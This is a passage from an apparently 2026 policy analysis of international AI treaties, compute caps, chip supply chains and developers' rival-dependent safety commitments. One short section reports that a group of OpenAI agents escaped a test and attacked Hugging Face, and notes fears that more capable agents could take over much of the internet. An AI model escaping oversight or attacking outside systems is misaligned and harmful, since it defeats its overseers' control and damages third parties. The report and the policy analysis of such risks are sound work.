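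The same terms could keep states from joining. A government that might regret the agreement would be risking its whole AI industry, so it would bargain much harder before signing. China might also be reluctant to accept terms that required it to hand over the domestic chip industry it has spent years building.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches that let either permanently disable the other's chips. Chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep running, or members could put important data centres in third countries. Any of these would make leaving the treaty less useful without requiring an attack. They would also give rivals leverage over a country's AI in any dispute, including one unrelated to the treaty.

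### A pause that depends on a finding

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would allow more training than the MIRI draft, because development above its compute threshold could go ahead unless the network of AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security, and how the company is run.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate models by their abilities, but argue that nobody can reliably predict those abilities before a model is trained. Tests may therefore find that a model is dangerous only after it exists and someone could steal or misuse it. A cap on computation avoids this problem but also stops some harmless models. Which approach is better depends mainly on how much warning tests can give and how bad a late warning would be.

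The treaty would also have to settle who must prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions, one of which is that of Luca Righetti, an AI researcher who assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene. He points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He therefore suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help.

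Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety instead. While the science is immature, almost every case could depend on who bears the burden of proof. Most models of uncertain safety would go ahead if the institutes had to prove danger, but the institutes might have to pause every model above the threshold if developers had to prove safety.

A pause on these terms would still need both the United States and China. If only one had joined, an adverse finding would stop its companies while the other's continued. The AI safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues listed in early 2025 included those of the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, but not China. China would be unlikely to stop a training run based on a finding by a network it did not belong to, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese finding against an American company.

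### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also by Miotti and Wasil, draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scholefield and colleagues report that it sets the limit at 10^21 FLOP and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about 18 hours, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips than under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

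Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead forbid development that posed an unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available, so their ban has an ending condition of the sort Finke discusses.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or models, as meeting its safety standards. Certified states could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states or to export chips to them.

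| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and above 10^24 is banned | American and Chinese inspectors approve runs, and the Council controls the limits |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above 10^21 FLOP | The parties review the limit each year |
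| Bilge | Training above 10^23 FLOP moves to a joint laboratory, and above 2.5 × 10^25 is banned | The treaty fixes both limits |
| Trager and colleagues | A jurisdiction fails to meet international standards | An international organisation certifies jurisdictions |

Under the certification scheme, a state's access to markets depends on its conduct, but other states' safety rules can stay in force whatever it does. The organisation could also require certified states to restrict trade with uncertified countries. A state that kept trading with them would then risk losing its own certificate, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries outside the scheme.

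This needs no minimum number of members to begin, but the pressure would be weak at first and would affect countries unequally. A small state that imports its chips would find it very hard to stay uncertified, but the United States and China have large home markets and their own chip industries, and many other countries would be reluctant to stop trading with either.

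## How much participation is enough when computing power is concentrated?

AI computing power is far more concentrated than the emissions that Kyoto and Paris counted, so a treaty could cover most of it with very few members. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent.

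On these figures, countries other than the United States have 25 per cent between them, so any weighted threshold above 25 per cent requires the United States to ratify. Countries other than China have 85 per cent, so any threshold above 85 per cent requires China as well. The two together have 90 per cent, so a threshold between 85 and 90 per cent would require both of them and no other country.

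The 55 per cent threshold used for Kyoto and Paris would work badly for AI, because the United States could meet it alone with its share of computing power. A cap might then bind American developers but not Chinese ones. An American government that would accept a cap only alongside China could not safely ratify such a treaty.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The figures for the United States and China match what the research group Epoch AI reported for large computing clusters in May 2025, counted by location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the data, warns that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, because many customers work remotely. Chinese developers, for instance, rent computing power in South-East Asia. Other estimates are based on where chips are shipped or who owns them.

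| What is counted | United States | China | Threshold above which China must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location (May 2025) | About 75% | 15% | 85% |
| AI chips acquired since 2022, by country (October 2026) | 72% | About 10% | 90% |
| AI chips, by owner (end of 2025) | At least 71% | Just over 5% | About 95% |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes for itself. In the third row, the American share belongs to just five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips.

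The choice of measure could decide whether China has a veto. With a threshold of 86 per cent, the treaty could not start without China if the parties counted clusters by their location in 2025. If they counted chips by destination, it could, because all the other countries together would have 90 per cent. The United States and China would have 82 per cent, too little to start the treaty by themselves.

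A country's measured share of computing power depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent by electrical power, roughly twice its share of computing power by ownership. One likely reason is that Chinese chips need more electricity to do the same work.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would have to admit to having these chips before they could count towards a threshold.

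### Counting states or naming them

A simple count of states avoids these disputes but ignores computing power. Even if all 164 other members of the United Nations ratified, a treaty without the United States, China and the 27 EU countries would cover only about 5 per cent of the world's computing power.

With the September 2026 figures, the main options compare as follows.

| Rule for entry into force | Needs the United States? | Needs China? | Who else could block it alone? |
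|---|---|---|---|
| Any 50 states | No | No | Nobody |
| 55% of computing power | Yes | No | Nobody |
| 86% of computing power | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| 96% of computing power | Yes | Yes | The European Union |
| The United States and China by name | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Those two, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Yes | Yes | Any of the other four |

Naming the United States and China has the same effect as the 86 per cent threshold, without requiring any measurement. The longer list adds the places whose firms control chip supply, but it makes failure more likely. If each party had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that every listed party ratified would be 90 per cent for a list of two and 74 per cent for a list of six. Each of the four additional parties would also gain a veto like the one Russia had over Kyoto, and China would not accept Taiwan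 as a party.

The treaty needs the four chip-making countries to control their exports, which they could do without ratifying it. Drafters could name only the United States and China as required ratifiers, and arrange the export controls in separate agreements that take effect on the same day. The chip-making countries would still have some bargaining power, but none of them could stop the whole treaty from entering into force.

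### How chip supply can restrain outsiders

Frontier AI chips depend on a chain of near-monopolies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it relies on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Nearly all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use.

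*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could monitor or even halt all production of advanced chips because so few factories make them. A coalition that includes these suppliers can therefore deny new chips to a country that has not joined the agreement.

While chip production is growing, a country that loses access to new chips quickly falls behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth rate has been steady, 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. A country that got no new chips for a year would therefore lose 60 per cent of its share of the world total.

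This matters less once the members cap their own training. The outsider then has to pass a frontier that is no longer advancing, and it may already have enough chips to do so.

### How far China can supply itself

China is the country best placed to do without foreign suppliers, but it is far from matching them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's most powerful chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

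Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Export controls also stop China from buying the best lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own before 2030.

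But China could break a low training cap without matching American production. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. At full speed, it could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under four hours, though a real training run would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

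So if China stayed out, chip controls would slow it down in an open race but would not hold it below a cap.

### The "hardwired pause"

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing that factories stop making chips capable of training frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Some could have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Three of the researchers, writing in Mint, say that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

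The existing chips would be the immediate problem. Inspectors would have to find and register nearly all of them, and check that nobody used them for training until the new chips replaced them. William Fithian, one of the paper's authors, argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that inspectors could do this. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. Equipment that expensive leaves sales and tax records, and anyone cheating would have to pretend for months to be doing other work. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

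Those figures are for advancing the frontier today. A violator could need fewer chips as training became more efficient, so the estimate of a decade depends on that trend.

Like an ordinary cap, the hardwired pause needs the United States and China to take part. The proposal assumes that both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so. Fithian thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that refused, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than reaching an agreement.

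Under the proposal, however, governments would need longer to resume training after a suspension. Under an ordinary cap, a government can keep its data centres ready and resume training within days of leaving. Once inference-only chips had replaced the old ones, it would first have to restart production of training chips, which would give the others time to respond. But if one country had hidden a large stock of old chips, the others could suspend the treaty and still be unable to catch up for a long time. A thorough count of existing chips is therefore even more important than under an ordinary cap. According to the paper, companies whose models had already won approval could also become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them.

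### What weakens an agreement after it starts

A treaty can meet its participation threshold and then cover less of the danger each year, while remaining legally in force.

More efficient training is probably the hardest change to stop. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These estimates exclude growth in the number of chips and gains from letting a finished model work longer on each question.

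The estimates differ enough to change the whole plan. Scher and colleagues cite one at the low end. If the high end is right, a fixed cap would weaken nearly as much in one year as it would in four under the estimate they cite. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across many sites, which could let them use clusters too small for inspectors to monitor.

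New data centres can turn a minor party into a key participant. Epoch AI's list of clusters includes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that could, on a very rough estimate, hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, put the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus, and American companies will help to operate it. A weighted threshold would credit the campus's chips to the United Arab Emirates if it counted them by location, but might credit many of them to the United States if it counted them by owner.

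American export policy can also change countries' shares of computing power. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that officials approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips are not always delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping such chips there. But if all of them had arrived and each was about as powerful as an H100, they would have equalled Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

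Restricted chips are getting past existing export controls. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* describes a study of six recent Chinese models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights contained traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. Training two of the models probably required thousands of these chips for two to three months.

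The traces do not show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Washington announced only in November 2026 that data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. If China joined a treaty, it could help enforce the controls, but smugglers could use similar routes to supply a country that had not joined.

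Published weights let an outsider skip training. Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. If a developer published a dangerous model's weights, chip controls could not recall them. Even if the developer kept the weights private and later deleted them, it could not prove to other countries that no copy remained.

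### How far behind is China?

The gap between American and Chinese models affects how long the United States could wait for China to join. Estimates of the gap differ because they measure different things.

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates the American lead at about 6.5 months, based on an index of model capabilities. The institute calculates that American developers' 16-fold advantage in training computation should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one.

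Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. It compared their scores on Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would choose the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Arena scores are a poor guide to dangerous abilities. In a joint American and British assessment, the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly worse on cyber tasks than the newest American models.

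Neither estimate shows how long China would need to catch up if American developers stopped. In a scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. In the model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but has less to copy as the gap closes. Twelve months is twice what Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to need.

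Gan then models a pause in which both countries continue to add chips. The gap in ability stays the same, but the follower could close it faster by secretly resuming training. In the example, the time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Each side has less time to respond to cheating, so deterring it takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

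These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but Epoch AI finds that new capacity doubles every nine, so a real agreement might have more time before a rival catches up. A hardwired pause would add further time by stopping the growth in chips that can train AI models. A more equal distribution of chips would leave less time. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. A treaty that let China buy more chips as a reward for joining could therefore become harder to sustain.

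### Are two countries enough?

Some advocates of a slowdown doubt that it requires even two countries. *America First*, an online essay, asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers an American slowdown valuable despite the threat from China, but recommends replacing it with an international one as soon as possible.

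Barnett thinks an agreement could plausibly grow from a core of the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. The two countries dominate both AI and world politics, so few others could resist them if they acted together. This approach would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if more countries stopped aligning with either power, and impossible if the two went to war with each other.

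MIRI emphasises that one reckless project outside the agreement could undo the benefit of all its members' restraint, and that a partial agreement slows the most careful developers while others carry on. Outsiders could also recruit researchers from member countries, or host work that members' companies could not legally do at home. A poor country with few chips would probably need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage, but a country with large data centres might not.

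MIRI also thinks a coalition that controls the chip supply can succeed without every country, and both sides accept that a capable outsider could defeat the agreement. They differ mainly in how soon they expect such an outsider to appear.

Enough chips for a frontier training run already exist outside the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18 per cent of AI computing power has gone to other countries. That share of Stanford HAI's world total is equivalent to about three million H100s, whereas GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 or more newer chips. But this computing power is spread over many countries, and American companies own a large part of it, so the United States could restrict its use directly. Few of the host countries have developers close to the frontier.

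For now, the United States and China could probably hold back the rest of the world if the chip-making countries cooperated and inspectors watched the few other countries with very large data centres. How long that would last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years. Only a rich country or a large company could gather that many unnoticed, if anyone could. If the computation fell sixtyfold each year, the same run would take about 28 chips after two years, and almost any country could be the outsider that MIRI fears.

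## Can AI developers' safety promises depend on what their rivals do?

No government has yet accepted a conditional limit on AI training, but several frontier developers have published safety policies that depend on what their competitors do. These policies are the closest working examples of the clauses an AI treaty would need. They are much weaker than a treaty because each company wrote its own policy, judges its own compliance and can change the policy at any time.

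### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has none

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company requires before releasing one. In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

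OpenAI had in effect given itself a right to suspend part of its promise if a rival's conduct triggered it. Like Japan under the 1930 naval treaty, it alone would judge whether it needed to respond.

There is a reasonable case for letting a developer's safety promises depend on what its rivals do. If anyone can already use a rival's model to help make a biological weapon, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm and may drive customers away. But every developer can reason the same way. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack each year, and each company that then weakens its own safeguards adds half a percentage point. If four companies did so, each could call its contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 7 per cent.

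The duty to stay more protective than the rival keeps companies from undercutting each other until no safeguards are left, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower theirs. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause mainly protects OpenAI from being undercut. It is a poor deterrent because a developer willing to release a dangerous model without safeguards is unlikely to fear that OpenAI will relax its own.

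Other companies had similar clauses. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's October 2024 policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

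### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed in that policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment.

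Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it writes of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In its defence, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

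An appendix lists three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those able to achieve in one year what would take two years at the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
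| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary | One competitor without a strong argument is enough to defeat it |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Does not necessarily include a delay |

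The second promise works like a participation threshold of 100 per cent. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance of all four qualifying would be only about 41 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most, and arguably the one for which outsiders most wanted a commitment. Anthropic must still publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve it.

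In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless. He says they also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The older policy already let Anthropic respond if a competitor went ahead without safeguards. Rather than keep its promise until that happened, Anthropic gave it up in advance, which is closer to withdrawing from a treaty than to suspending it. Anthropic's rules require board approval for a change but no advance notice, so the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. According to Anthropic's list of versions, it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. The first of those revisions, in April, kept the appendix on competitors.

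### From coordinated pausing to "Pacing the Frontier"

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a different response to a dangerous model. Under this early and detailed scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place.

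OpenAI's clause and coordinated pausing have similar triggers, but one company's dangerous model can make the others less careful under OpenAI's clause, while coordinated pausing makes them stop.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or hire one auditor to test all their models. Governments could also require pauses by law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a particular obstacle.

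In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar proposal. According to a summary from Fudan University, leading laboratories would slow or pause frontier training together to give safety research and public institutions time to adapt. Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. A credible slowdown would require several laboratories in several countries to accept the same conditions and be able to verify each other's compliance. The 2023 policy had required much less, since only Anthropic had to act.

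A month later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among more than 1,200 signatories. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

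The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later but did not commit their companies to slowing down. That made the statement easy to sign, but it gave companies nothing to reciprocate. The Institute for Progress suggests that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare the means needed to verify compliance.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the companies should start slowing down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

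His plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. For that step, the company promised to give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

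Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes what Anthropic offered from what it asked for. Anthropic offered to let evaluators in, which costs money and exposes secrets, so the promise is somewhat credible. The steps it asked for would also bind competitors and required government action.

Rivals responded within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse but do little about a model that escaped from a test inside the company.

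According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei compared the third level, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to the American–Soviet agreements that capped missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can measure self-improvement. The first step could help, since evaluators inside a company could see what its chips were doing, but no Chinese company had agreed to admit them.

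The article also calls the plan inconsistent, because Amodei wanted the United States to slow down while using export controls to widen its lead over China. It notes that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing rival stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

### "Go ahead"

The next day David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He added that customers already wanted more predictable models and that the companies would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He said that making a slowdown depend on new regulation would look like blackmail.

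He was right that no law stops a company from delaying its own models. The two leaders call for restraint but continue to train models, which shows that they either fear falling behind more than they fear the technology or doubt that a pause by one company would reduce the danger much.

The problem remains even in a duopoly. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, OpenAI would take the lead. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead would also have little effect if the two companies were level, because neither could be confident of a lasting lead.

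Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He also told them to stop pretending that such an agreement required suspending antitrust law, but this claim was less well supported.

### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that simply restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

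An agreement to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first group, and the firm thinks a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. Companies would face less risk if they invested in safety research together while each set its own timetable. A company can admit evaluators without any agreement with a competitor.

The companies also lack official guidance. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article, notes that American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by summer 2026.

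Soon after the exchange between Amodei and Altman, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They based their complaint on public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

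An accusation is not proof, but the case shows a legal disadvantage of conditional promises. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do has made something close to an offer, and a rival that publicly matches it may appear to have accepted. A company that slows down unconditionally has offered no bargain. American law may therefore discourage the kind of promise that would best protect a company from falling behind.

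*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes an objection from the head of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with a concern.

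Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Developers could probably rely on that precedent to warn each other about a dangerous ability, which is one part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The precedent does not clearly cover the part in which all developers pause.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a fair point that heavy regulation would favour large, established companies over new ones. It also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei named, because one of METR's funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic. Competitors would have to trust such an evaluator before they let its findings trigger a pause.

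### Signatures without triggers

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight: internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee.

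The Accord has no trigger that would oblige anyone to stop after a finding of danger, or release the other companies if one breached it. It also has no penalties. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

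Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets no common testing method, so each company can also choose its own auditor. Two companies could both comply while applying very different standards. A clause that made one company's restraint depend on another's would need a shared measure, which the signatories have so far promised only to discuss.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Developers could one day use shared warnings to decide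 when to pause, but the signatories did not promise to pause when they received one.

Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and rules to pace the frontier. Amodei said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

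In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted a clearer answer on whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. If he would, his objection is to pausing unilaterally, and a treaty could meet it; otherwise, even a perfectly verified agreement would not persuade him.

### Did acting first draw more cooperation?

The unconditional step got the quickest response. OpenAI matched it the day Anthropic announced it, and the Accord later asked for outside evaluation at six companies. The second and third steps won endorsements but no binding commitments. The online essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* contrasts the support from rival companies with Trump's refusal to slow down and an attack on the plan in Chinese state media.

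The two kinds of promise differed in much more than their conditions. Admitting evaluators is far less of a burden on a company than slowing its research, raises fewer antitrust problems, and does not need China to take part. OpenAI also had its own reasons to act: it had lost control of its agents in July, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. OpenAI might have accepted just as quickly if Anthropic had offered to admit evaluators only on condition that OpenAI did the same.

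A developer can also match a rival's announcement without matching its conduct. Anthropic gave six METR staff access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, each working within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz welcomes these steps but thinks that, to protect their intellectual property, both companies gave less access than they had promised.

Anthropic's original pause commitment is a less encouraging case. It was unconditional in most circumstances and far more demanding than admitting evaluators. Other developers copied the general form of the policy, and GovAI credits such frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind included the rival-dependent clauses described above in their versions. Anthropic abandoned its commitment after less than two and a half years, citing what its competitors might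 do.

Together, the two cases suggest that a company can lead by example when others can follow with little sacrifice or risk. They offer no evidence that if one company made a large sacrifice by pausing alone, its rivals would pause too. There are too few companies, and too many other differences between the promises, to separate the effect of a condition from the effect of how much a promise demands.

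### Binding companies through their governments

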